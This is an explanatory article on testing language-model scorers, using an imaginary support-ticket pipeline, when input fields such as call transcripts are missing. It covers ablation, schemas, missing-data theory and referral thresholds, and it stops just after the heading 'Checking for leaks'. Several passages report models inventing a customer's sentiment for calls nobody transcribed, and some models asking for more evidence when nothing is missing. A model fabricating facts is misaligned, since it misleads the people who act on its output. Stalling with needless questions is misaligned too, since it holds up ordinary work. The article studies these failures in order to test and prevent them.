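# Testing how language-model pipelines behave when input data are missing

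## What can happen when part of the input is missing

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many companies now place such models inside language-model pipelines, which are larger systems where no person reads the model's output. The model receives a record, such as a support ticket or an insurance claim, and returns a score, a label or a completed form that other software acts on. A model used this way is a scorer.

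Records often arrive incomplete. For example, when a call isn't recorded or a database query fails, a field (one named piece of the record) is blank when the record reaches the model. The model may then give the same answer as before, give a more cautious one, invent the missing facts, or return something the software cannot read. To learn which, a tester removes the field on purpose and compares the output with the output for the full record. Removing the field is called an ablation, and the run on the full record is called the complete-input control.

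### One ticket, four outcomes

Take a software company that uses a scorer to sort its customer-support tickets. The company is imaginary, though products of this sort exist: Zendesk's *Automatically classifying tickets with intelligent triage* describes a feature that gives each new ticket one of five sentiment labels, from Very Positive to Very Negative. It can classify phone calls too, but only if the subscriber has switched call transcription on. The imaginary scorer reads six fields: the customer's message, the call transcript, the account type, the number of earlier contacts, a flag for a current outage, and the product version. It returns an urgency score from 1 to 10, a sentiment label and a one-line reason. One ticket looks like this:

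```json
{
  "message": "I rang this morning about the export. Please call me back.",
  "call_transcript": null,
  "account_type": "business",
  "earlier_contacts": 3,
  "outage": false,
  "product_version": "4.2"
}
```

During the call, the customer explained that the payroll export had failed and that 200 people would go unpaid unless someone fixed it by five o'clock. The transcript never arrived, so the record contains none of this. Four things can happen: the score stays the same, the system degrades or abstains, it fabricates, or it crashes. Degrading and abstaining count as one outcome because in both cases the output shows that data are missing, but the table has an example of each. The first row gives the scorer's output for the full record, and the other rows show possible results for the record without the transcript.

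| Case | Urgency | Sentiment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 9 | negative | Payroll export failing, staff unpaid after 5 p.m. |
| The score holds | 9 | neutral | Fourth contact, customer wants a call back. |
| The system degrades | 5 | null | No transcript. Fourth contact about the export, details unknown. |
| The system abstains | null | null | Call transcript missing, urgency cannot be determined. |
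| The system fabricates | 7 | negative | Customer was angry on the phone about lost data. |
| The system crashes | – | – | No output, only an error message. |

An unchanged score is the hardest of these results to judge. Here 9 is the right score for the full record, but nothing in the remaining five fields supports it. The scorer may give a high number to anyone with three earlier contacts, or it may not use transcripts. To help distinguish these explanations, a second ticket could have the same five fields plus a transcript in which the customer reports that the export works again and asks the company to close the case. If that ticket also gets a 9, the transcript had no influence on the original score. On other tickets, an unchanged score is correct. If the customer had put the payroll deadline in the written message, the transcript would only repeat it, and the urgency should stay at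 9 when the transcript is missing.

An ablation removes information from the input, so the correct answer may change, and an unchanged output is not automatically a pass. Tests with typos or paraphrases change the wording but keep the information, so the answer should stay the same. Tests with hostile inputs add text written to mislead the model.

The 5 with a null sentiment is an example of graceful degradation, in which the system does what the remaining fields support and reports what is missing. A system that abstains returns no value and explains why. Both responses leave a record that a person or program can act on.

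The fabricated output leaves no such trace. The reason it gives describes a conversation that appears nowhere in the record. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested nearly the same case on real models, using support tickets whose calls nobody had transcribed. When the form required a sentiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied one in all 20 trials, for example "frustrated" for a customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts.

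The pipeline can crash before or after the model runs. The code that assembles the prompt may stop when it finds no transcript. Or the model may truthfully reply in an ordinary sentence that it has no transcript, and the receiving program, which expects a form, fails to parse the reply, as it would any other broken output. Two of Anthropic's Claude models replied this way on every untranscribed ticket in Usman's trials.

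### Why a fabrication raises no error

Whether anyone notices depends on what the receiving software checks, and mostly it checks form. Programs usually exchange records in JSON, the notation of the ticket above, in which each name has a value: text, a number, true or false, a list, a nested record, or null. JSON alone leaves a lot open. Droettboom (2023), in *Understanding JSON Schema*, describes George Washington in two ways, once with the birthday "February 22, 1732" and once with "1732-02-22". Both are valid JSON, although a program that expects one may be unable to use the other. A schema removes the ambiguity. It is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that a record must have. The ticket scorer's output has this one:

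```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "urgency":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10 },
    "sentiment": { "type": "string",
                   "enum": ["positive", "neutral", "negative"] },
    "reason":    { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["urgency", "sentiment", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "required" line makes an output invalid if it lacks any of the three fields. The "enum" list limits the sentiment to one of three words. Null is a value, distinct from false, 0 and an empty string. According to JSON Schema's *null* page, it is also not equivalent to leaving the field out. A required field can therefore hold null if the schema permits it. This schema does not, so the degraded and abstaining outputs in the table would both be invalid. To allow them, the designer would change the type of the urgency and the sentiment to "this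 type or null" and add null to the enum list. Null would then be an escape value, a permitted output meaning that the answer cannot be determined.

A model that only has the schema in its prompt will sometimes break it. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that even a model trained to follow complicated schemas scored only 93% on OpenAI's benchmark, and that adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and can normally choose any token in its vocabulary at each step. Under constrained decoding, the software works out before each step which tokens would keep the output valid under the schema, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Once the ticket scorer has written the name "sentiment" and an opening quotation mark, it can continue only with the beginnings of "positive", "neutral"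 or "negative", so it cannot write "unknown" even if that word had a high probability before the software set it to zero.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same technique and the same guarantee that required fields will be present and types will be correct. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, says developers must mark every field as required and suggests a "type or null" union for values that may be absent. It also warns that the model always tries to fit the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. A required field with no way to mark a missing value may therefore itself cause fabrication.

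None of these mechanisms compares the output with the facts. "Negative" is on the list of labels, so it passes the check whether the customer called in anger or never called at all. Droettboom notes that a schema cannot express every constraint on data and that complicated formats usually need a second check, of meaning, in ordinary code. For the ticket, that code would have to establish that the record supports the label, which is much harder than confirming that the label is one of three words. A crash can be detected without checking meaning, because the program produces an error when it attempts an operation it cannot carry out, such as parsing a sentence as JSON.

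Small details of the code can determine whether a bad answer raises an exception or produces an empty value. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) tested 26 models on a classification task and read their answers with a short program. Malformed JSON raised an exception, which the program caught and counted as a failure. When a model wrote "datamodellename" where the program expected "datamodelname", the lookup returned an empty value without raising an exception.

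Silent failures also occurred in machine-learning systems before language models. In *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, Colyer recounts an outage at Google in which a request for data began to fail on part of the traffic and returned the error code -1. Because the field held whole numbers, -1 looked like a normal value. The failed values entered the next day's training data, and the model learned to predict -1. *Changing Data Sources in the Age of Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2023) similarly describes an error message as the fortunate outcome when a data provider adds or removes a column, because otherwise the change goes unnoticed and causes damage later.

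*The Crash Was Load-Bearing*, a blog post from July 2026, argues that language models have made this worse. A conventional parser would have stopped at a missing customer tier, but a model guesses the tier from the customer's spending or email domain and is right often enough that nobody complains. The post offers no measurements, and the Google outage shows that older pipelines did not reliably stop either. The mechanism is still plausible, because a language model can accept almost any text, including a blank, whereas Google's pipeline accepted the -1 only because it happened to be a valid number.

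A missing input can also cause an error long after it first goes missing. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes of July 19, 2024 to a single missing input. The fault was in security software and didn't involve a language model. The definition of one type of detection rule listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch went unnoticed from February because the test rules and the first live ones had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position. Then the company sent out a rule that needed the actual 21st value, and the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. Testing the ticket scorer only on tickets with uninformative transcripts can miss the same kind of fault, because the missing field does no harm until a case depends on it.

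### How data go missing

Call transcripts can be missing for ordinary reasons. Aircall, a supplier of business phone systems, lists the usual ones for its service: recording or transcription is off for that number, the audio is poor, the call began between colleagues, or an inbound call lasted less than 15 seconds. A transcript may also not be ready yet. Processing takes about 30% of the length of the call on average, so the transcript of a ten-minute call appears about three minutes after the call ends. A scorer that runs as soon as a call ends would miss nearly every transcript, but an engineer who opened the same tickets an hour later would find the transcripts in place.

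The other fields can also go missing. An upstream team renames the account type to "plan", and code that looks for the old name finds nothing. A customer leaves the product version blank on the web form. A search for earlier contacts comes back empty because the database timed out, and the code turns the empty result into 0. This is worse than a blank, because 0 is also the true value for a new customer. The outage flag has the same problem if it defaults to false when the status service doesn't respond. The 0 and the false are silent absences, because nothing in the prompt shows that data are missing. Adding a line such as "earlier contacts: lookup failed" would make it an announced absence.

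When a gap in the input is ambiguous, the output can be ambiguous too. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned operators' shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew. One version satisfied its schema on 47% of 15 synthetic logs, and every failure came from a log in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. Sections of the summary were empty, and a reader could not tell whether the shift had been uneventful or the software had failed.

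The reason for a gap also affects what one can conclude from it. Statisticians classify these reasons using distinctions from *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the distinctions with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out, readings disappear by chance, and the data are "missing completely at random". If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the analyst knows the surface for each reading, the data are "missing at random", a confusing name which means that chance alone decides which readings are missing among those on the same kind of surface. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the data are "missing not at random", because the chance of a gap depends on the missing weight itself, and the average of the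 remaining readings is too low.

If a server drops one support-ticket upload in fifty, regardless of who is calling, the gaps carry no information about urgency. But a transcript missing because of Aircall's 15-second minimum can be evidence of urgency. A customer who hangs up after ten seconds on a fourth attempt leaves no transcript and may well be angrier than most, so a scorer that raised the urgency because the transcript was missing could be right.

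Knowing whether laboratory tests were ordered can help predict a patient's outcome, even without the results. *Preserving Informative Presence* compared two versions of a hospital early-warning model. One used five vital signs and the patient's age. The other also used a yes-or-no indicator of whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests. Adding the indicator raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who goes on to have the event above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is chance.) The gain is modest, but the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

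That model could learn the pattern from past patients. A general-purpose language model that has never seen the company's old tickets has no such records to learn from, and it receives the same null for a dropped upload as for a ten-second call. The prompt could explain what a missing transcript tends to mean, but *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) warns that the reasons data are missing may change once a model is in use, and that predictions relying on those reasons then get worse. If the company starts to transcribe short calls, a missing transcript will no longer be a sign that somebody hung up, and an instruction to treat it as one will push the wrong tickets to the top of the queue.

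## Deciding what the system should do without each field

If a tester removes the call transcript from the payroll ticket and the urgency score falls from 9 to 5, the drop may be a sensible response to lost evidence or an error that leaves 200 people unpaid. The tester can't judge whether this drop, or an unchanged 9, is a pass or a failure until someone has decided what the scorer should do without a transcript. Someone must write that decision down before the test, because almost any output looks reasonable to a person who has already seen it.

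The system needs a written rule for each missing field, because models disagree about what to do, and without a rule nobody can say which of them is wrong. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic patients, with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence about each patient revealed. In each of the 200 resulting states, the models saw the same evidence and had to give a diagnosis, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. At least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the states.

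A dated file is enough for this purpose. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, went further and stored a hash of the hypotheses and tests before the main run. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone edits the text.

### Four questions about each field

What the system should do without a field depends on four questions, asked in this order: is the field necessary, can the system recover its content from elsewhere, is its absence informative, and how serious is each kind of error? An early answer can settle the decision. For example, if the field isn't necessary, the output should stay the same without it, and the later questions don't need answers.

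Whether a field is necessary depends on the output and the individual record. The account type may affect urgency but not sentiment, and a null transcript doesn't matter if the customer never phoned. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) treats such gaps as structural, meaning the value is absent because the check that would produce it does not apply. The ticket record should therefore distinguish "no call" from "call, but no transcript". A ticket with no call is complete, and the scorer should handle it normally.

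One can also measure how necessary a field is. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) does this by subtracting the accuracy without the context from the accuracy with it. This is useful for ranking fields, but an average hides the rare record on which a field is decisive. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead classified individual removals. They deleted parts of a task description and ran AI agents on what was left. They called a removal outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded anyway. Of 233 candidates built from one set of office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. The other 18 had become different tasks. For example, deleting the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a clear request for all users, so an agent that returns all users has not made an error.

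A field should count as **recoverable** only if another field states its content or a second lookup can fetch it. This is easy to confuse with being guessable. A customer with a company email address probably has a business account, so the account type is guessable, but the record doesn't establish it. Pu and colleagues had a model rate each piece of information for criticality and guessability, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and ranked the pieces by criticality × (1 − guessability). A critical detail therefore scores 1 if nobody could guess it and 0 if anyone could. This ranking is sensible for choosing which fields to test first, but too lenient for deciding what a scorer may assert.

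**Informative absence**, where a missing field is itself evidence, needs an explanation in the prompt. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, asked models to estimate the risk of death for 500 patients in a coronary care unit from their laboratory tests. Doctors order some of these tests only when they suspect trouble, so an unordered test suggests a slightly lower risk. They scored the estimates by log-loss, a penalty that grows as a model puts less probability on what happened. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, the loss was 0.533 when the prompt left out unmeasured tests and 0.534 when it listed them as "Not measured". Hinting that the model should work out what the gaps might mean raised the loss to 0.568, while stating explicitly how missing tests relate to the outcome lowered it to 0.426. A scorer that should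 treat a missing transcript as a possible sign of an angry customer therefore needs an explicit instruction to do so.

### The expected behaviour for six fields

The table below applies the first three questions to the support ticket. The entries are the imaginary company's choices, and another company could reasonably choose differently.

| Missing field | Needed for urgency? | Recoverable? | Is the gap informative? | Expected output |
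|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Usually | Yes, if a transcript covers the same problem | Rarely | Score from the transcript. If there is none, return null for urgency and sentiment and refer to a person. |
| Call transcript | Yes, if the message only mentions a call | Sometimes, by waiting for it or ringing the customer | Possibly, since very short calls leave none | Same score if the message states the problem. Otherwise null for both values, and refer. |
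| Account type | Only for borderline tickets | Yes, from the customer database | No | Score as a standard account and report the assumption. Same sentiment. |
| Earlier contacts | Somewhat | Yes, by repeating the query | No | Score from the other fields and report the failed lookup. Never describe the ticket as a first contact. |
| Outage flag | Yes, if the customer reports a service failure | Yes, by querying the status service again | Possibly, since an outage can take down the status service too | Refer if the customer reports a service failure. Otherwise same score, with the outage status given as unknown. |
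| Product version | No | Often, from the account | No | Same urgency and sentiment. The reason mentions no version. |

The output schema has to allow the nulls, which is the purpose of escape values. The file should also define how close two scores must be to count as the "same score", such as within one point, because a model may give the same input different scores on different runs.

The payroll ticket tests very little of this table. The transcript alone contains the deadline, so the urgency should stay at 9 when any other field is removed. Five of the six ablations would therefore only check whether the scorer changes the urgency when an irrelevant field is missing. Testing the outage flag requires a ticket whose urgency depends on that flag, and the same is true of the other fields.

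### A low score is not always the cautious one

Referring a ticket to a person costs money, so the entries that specify it need a justification. Suppose the loss is 20 for a missed urgent ticket, 1 for a false alarm, 0.5 for a human review and 0 for a correct score, in any unit. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewer is always right. If the remaining fields leave a probability *p* that the ticket is urgent, the average loss is 20*p* for a low score, 1 − *p* for a high score and 0.5 for a review.

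| Chance of urgency | Low score | High score | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Low score |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Review |
| 60% | 12.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | High score |

At 10%, the ticket is probably not urgent, but a low score still has by far the highest expected loss. Review is better than a low score when 20*p* is more than 0.5, which means *p* is above 2.5%. It is better than a high score when 1 − *p* is more than 0.5, which means *p* is below 50%. The company should therefore send the ticket to a person when *p* is between 2.5% and 50%.

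If nobody is available to review, the expected cost is 20*p* for scoring low and 1 − *p* for scoring high. These are equal when *p* is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and above that the scorer should err high. At that point both scores cost 20/21, about 0.95, so a review that costs more than 0.95 is never worthwhile. If reviewers miss one urgent ticket in ten, the cost of review at *p* = 10% rises by 0.2 to 0.7, which is still the lowest of the three. If a transcript will settle the question in three minutes, it is worth waiting for when the delay costs less than the 0.5 that the company would otherwise spend on a review.

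A score in the middle of the scale is no safer than a low one, because the harm depends on how the ticket is handled. If the company alerts its staff only at 7 or above, a ticket scored 5 waits as long as one scored 1. Giving the ticket a 5 with a note about the missing transcript is graceful degradation only if a person or program acts on the note.

In other uses, the cautious direction is the opposite. If a high score triggers an automatic refund, a wrong low score is the safer error because it only delays a payment, whereas a wrong high score loses money. In emergency medicine, the cautious choice is to treat a case as more urgent. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models sort medical cases into four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. When a model's five answers to a case tied, the paper used the more severe one, following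 clinical convention.

A designer can't count on a model to err in the right direction on its own. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 underrated the urgency of 7.1% of the clear cases when it had to pick a level and 25.6% when it replied in free text.

### Chow's rule and selective prediction

This calculation is a version of a pattern-recognition rule that Chow derived in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for when a classifier should refuse to classify. If every error carries a penalty of 1 and every refusal a penalty of *r*, then an answer that is correct with probability *q* has an expected penalty of 1 − *q*, so the classifier should answer when *q* is greater than 1 − *r* and refuse otherwise. Chow's rule has one threshold because all errors carry the same penalty. The ticket scorer's errors carry different penalties, so it needs two thresholds, a 97.5% probability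 of being right for calling a ticket not urgent and 50% for calling one urgent.

Recent tests of language models build the same trade-off into their scoring. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, describes evaluations that give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. For questions with two possible answers, Jiang finds that abstaining brings no gain up to *t* = 1/2, because one of the answers always has at least an even chance of being right. This matches Chow's rule when the penalty for a refusal is at least half the penalty for an error.

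Selective prediction generalises this to a whole stream of cases. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes it using two functions, one that makes the prediction and one that decides whether to accept it. Coverage is the fraction of cases the system accepts, and risk is the average loss on those cases. The designer either minimises risk for a given coverage or maximises coverage for a given risk. The first option suits a company with a fixed number of reviewers. If they can handle 50 of the day's 1,000 tickets, coverage must be at least 95%. The company should then review the 50 tickets where review saves the most, even though the cost rule alone might refer 200.

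All of this depends on the estimated probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For the ticket, underestimating the probability costs more than overestimating it. If the company estimates 10% and the truth is 2%, it pays 0.5 for a review when a low score would have cost 0.4. If it estimates 2% and the truth is 10%, it assigns the low score at a cost of 2.0 when a review would have cost 0.5.

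The company could estimate how many of these tickets are urgent by having staff follow up a sample whose transcripts were really missing. This would be better than taking 400 similar old tickets, hiding their transcripts and counting how many turned out to be urgent. If 40 did, the true rate would be roughly 7% to 13%, well inside the range for review. But that sample would include only tickets that had transcripts, so it would miss callers who hang up after ten seconds and leave none.

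Writing the threshold into the prompt may not work. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions, instructing them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect, lowering the rate by 0.8 percentage points. These are small models, and Moon notes that four frontier models in earlier work did abstain more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored below a policy of always abstaining.

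It is safer to apply the cost rule in ordinary code, to a probability that somebody has checked against outcomes. A company should calibrate that probability on its own tickets. When Moon calibrated the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set, the external rule did worse than the prompt with the abstention line.

### Stop, assume or ask

People who build these systems tend to favour one of three policies for when a required input is missing. The system can stop, continue and disclose an assumption, or either ask for the input or refer the case to a person. There is a good argument for each policy.

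The case for stopping comes from the history of the internet. A 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol advised that software be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior", which became known as Postel's principle after the document's editor, Jon Postel. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, published as RFC 9413, argue that tolerating faulty input does cumulative harm. A program that accepts a fault gives the sender no reason to fix it. Other programs come to depend on the fault, and eventually everyone has to support it. In their example, some servers using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. These servers were so common that all client developers had to work around the bug. Thomson and Schinazi recommend fatal errors for conditions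 the specification doesn't cover, because such errors get attention.

*The Crash Was Load-Bearing* applies this argument to language models. If a scorer guesses the value of a renamed field, the team that renamed it never learns that it broke something. The post recommends checking for required fields before the model runs and sending records that fail to a separate queue, where software counts them and alerts an engineer. The argument is stronger inside one company than on the internet, because the team that renamed the field is easy to contact.

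Stopping fails when the sender can't fix the fault or when the reaction is out of proportion to it. Engineers can't make customers fill in the product version. If 300 tickets a day lack it and each one goes to a reviewer, the company spends 150 units a day to recover a field that doesn't affect the score. Thomson and Schinazi describe a similar problem in BGP, the protocol routers use to exchange routes. The standard required a router to reset its whole session with a neighbour after one invalid update. Many operators ignored this and dropped only the affected route, and a later standard replaced the reset with graded rules. Thomson and Schinazi also limit their advice to software that people can update, and the board that published it approved it broadly but not unanimously, because of concerns about how widely it applies. A more basic problem is that if the payroll ticket sits in a queue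 that nobody reads before five o'clock, stopping it does as much harm as giving it a low score.

The case for disclosed assumptions is that most gaps don't matter, and a system that halts at every one is useless. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model should fill routine gaps from context and ask focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but the rule seems reasonable. There is some evidence that it can work. When Pu and colleagues removed background knowledge from a small group of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 still solved 91.7% of them, and allowing it to ask questions did not improve the result.

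The assumption has to reach someone who can correct it, and in a pipeline it often won't. If the receiving program reads the urgency score and discards the reason, nobody sees "assuming a standard account". Stating an assumption also doesn't make the answer any better. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave them to three AI research agents. Most often the agents answered without noticing that anything was missing. In three of four conditions, quality fell more in runs where an agent stated an assumption than in runs where it noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps. If so, the runs with stated assumptions were harder cases to begin with, and the comparison can't show that stating the assumption lowered quality. The answers still cited their evidence about as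 accurately as before the details were removed, so a check of the citations would not catch that they answered a somewhat different question.

Asking for the missing information is the only policy that can recover it. When Pu and colleagues removed the name or location of a data source, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 40.8% of the tasks by itself and 83.7% when it could put questions to a simulated user. But questions take up people's time, and some models ask more of them for the same gain. Across all the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but Sonnet asked in 73% of its runs, while GPT-5.2 asked in 97% and put more questions each time.

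Some models ask for more evidence when none is missing. Yang and Wu found that Qwen 3.8 27B did so in half of such cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. They also tested Qwen with only the choice to diagnose or abstain, and found that adding the option to ask prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones. Prompting may not fix the unnecessary requests. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

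A system that tries to ask about a missing field can also end up stopping without helping. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes stopping to ask a clarifying question from silent failure, in which the agent neither does the task nor asks about it. One model asked three times as often inside OpenAI's Codex software as inside an alternative, possibly because Codex offers "ask the user" as an explicit action. A scorer needs both an action like this and someone available to answer. If every ticket with a missing field goes to the same two reviewers, urgent tickets can get stuck behind less urgent ones.

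No single policy suits every field the ticket scorer uses. If the product version is missing, the scorer should carry on, because the version can't change what happens to the ticket. If the account type has been renamed, the scorer should alert the engineers and process the ticket on a disclosed assumption. If the transcript is missing, the scorer should send the ticket to a person, because the transcript could move it from the back of the queue to the front. The right policy depends on whether any plausible value of the field would change the action and, if so, whether a wrong action would be worse than the trouble of finding out the value.

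### When experts disagree about sufficiency

Someone has to decide whether the remaining fields are enough, and experts often disagree. Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency physicians rate each case independently. Of the 667 cases, 217 remained ambiguous, and the physicians' agreement on those was barely better than chance. The researchers left these cases out of the accuracy score and kept a range of defensible answers for each.

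Other projects force a decision when annotators disagree. For questions about video clips, *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) sent conflicts between two annotators to a senior expert and marked any that stayed unresolved as requiring abstention. This is convenient, but it counts a system as wrong for answering a question that one competent annotator thought answerable. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) used a more careful method. When one of two experts abstained, an adjudicator checked the other's answer against the patient's record before accepting it. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted a task as answerable only if the data were sufficient and consistent, and kept a test case only if at least 90% of the expert votes were that it was valid. That gives clean labels but leaves out the disputed cases that a real pipeline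 will encounter.

Even an official label can be wrong about whether the input contains enough information for an answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician reviewed a small sample of triage replies without seeing the labels. In one case, the model gave the labelled answer, but the clinician thought it should have deferred because only time would show whether the symptoms would develop or subside. In another, the clinician read the model's hedged reply as a deferral and thought the case called for a definite urgent recommendation.

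Much of this disagreement may be about how serious each kind of error is. Two support agents can both believe that a ticket has a 10% chance of being urgent, yet one will call the record sufficient for a low score while the other wants to ring the customer. It helps to have the manager who answers for missed tickets decide how serious each error is, and to have experienced agents estimate the probability without seeing the model's output. Many disputes then make no difference to the decision. If one agent says 5% and another says 40%, both estimates fall between 2.5% and 50%, so both lead to a review. If one says 1% and the other 10%, the estimates fall on either side of the 2.5% threshold and lead to different decisions. The tester should then accept either a low score or a referral on that ticket, and report such tickets separately from those with a settled answer.

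## Removing fields and checking that the information is gone

Once the company has a written rule for each missing field, a tester can start removing fields and comparing the results with the rules. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the complete tickets and keep the ones the scorer handles correctly.
2. Remove one field from each.
3. Check that nothing else in the input reveals what the field contained.
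4. Run the tickets again and compare each output with the expected behaviour.
5. Repeat the test with pairs of fields, and with larger amounts of data removed.

The third step is the easiest to neglect. A tester who misses that the customer's message also states the payroll deadline will mark a correct 9 as a failure.

### Starting with tickets the scorer gets right

If the scorer gives the complete payroll ticket a 4, it did not account for the deadline in the transcript, so another 4 with the transcript removed is no evidence of how it handles missing data. The tester should set such tickets aside before removing anything.

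Keeping only the tickets that the scorer got right on complete input can create a false result. Suppose the scorer has an 80% chance of getting any ticket right on each run. A tester runs 250 tickets once and keeps the 200 or so that came out right. If the tester runs those 200 again with nothing removed, about 40 will come out wrong. Comparing the runs with a field removed to the runs used for selection would show a drop of about 20 percentage points even if removing the field had no effect. The tester can avoid this by running the selected tickets again on complete input and using those new runs as the control.

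The rejected tickets are still worth counting. If the scorer mishandles most tickets with long transcripts, the remaining sample will be mainly tickets with short transcripts, and the results may not apply to those with long ones.

### Four forms of a missing field

A field can be missing in several forms, and each one imitates a different fault.

| Form | What the record contains | Fault it imitates |
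|---|---|---|
| Key deleted | No `call_transcript` line | Another team renamed the field, or an older program never sent it. |
| Null | `"call_transcript": null` | The transcript isn't ready, or the database has no matching row. |
| Empty string | `"call_transcript": ""` | The transcription service returned a file with no words in it. |
| Explicit notice | `"call_transcript": "Unavailable: transcription failed"` | The pipeline caught a fault and reported it. |

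A deleted key is a silent absence, and so is an image that the code drops before sending the text to the model. The notice is an announced absence. Null or an empty string shows the scorer that the field has no value but not why, and an empty string could also mean that nobody spoke on the call.

The number of earlier contacts is an integer and the outage flag is true or false, so an empty string in either field may stop the code before the model runs. The tester can use 0 and false instead, which imitates code that replaces the missing result of a failed lookup with an ordinary value.

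The tester should edit the record before the code builds the prompt, because the real fault would occur there. The tester should then read the finished prompt, because some code prints null as the word "None". Other code skips empty fields, so a deleted key and a null produce the same prompt.

There is good evidence that the form of a gap can affect whether a model notices it. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test items were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. Fu and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that were missing) with recall (the share of missing lines that were listed). They then repeated the test with a marker in place of each deleted line.

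| Model | No marker | Ten underscores | The words "missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The words raised the scores by 16 to 22 points. The paper reports an average improvement of 41.9%, which is relative to the starting scores. The underscores, which resemble an empty string, helped less than the words, which resemble an explicit notice.

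Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from other positions in a text. A deleted line leaves no position to draw from. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would make the task easier for any reader. The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may also struggle to notice when a long record lacks only one field.

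Newer models are much better at this. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a file format for making evaluations reproducible, reran the test on 3,278 items with Claude 4 Sonnet and no markers. The model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but on code changes it scored only 44.7 with the original prompt and 23.4 with a more generic one. With both prompts it found more than 92% of the missing lines, but it also listed many that were not missing. With the generic prompt, it listed 26 lines on average when fewer than four were missing.

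The software around the model also affected the scores. In the first full run, F1 over all items together was 71.3 with the original prompt and 58.6 with the generic one. After the experimenters split the work into smaller batches and reran the batches that failed basic checks, the scores rose to 96.1 and 91.6.

A scorer has a harder task than this, because it is given one record and no complete copy to compare it with. It also has to act on the gap after detecting it. The "Not measured" labels that Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi tested made almost no difference without an explanation in the prompt. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models may detect that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. A test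 of the explicit notice should therefore include a version with instructions in the prompt for what to do when the notice appears.

### Checking for leaks

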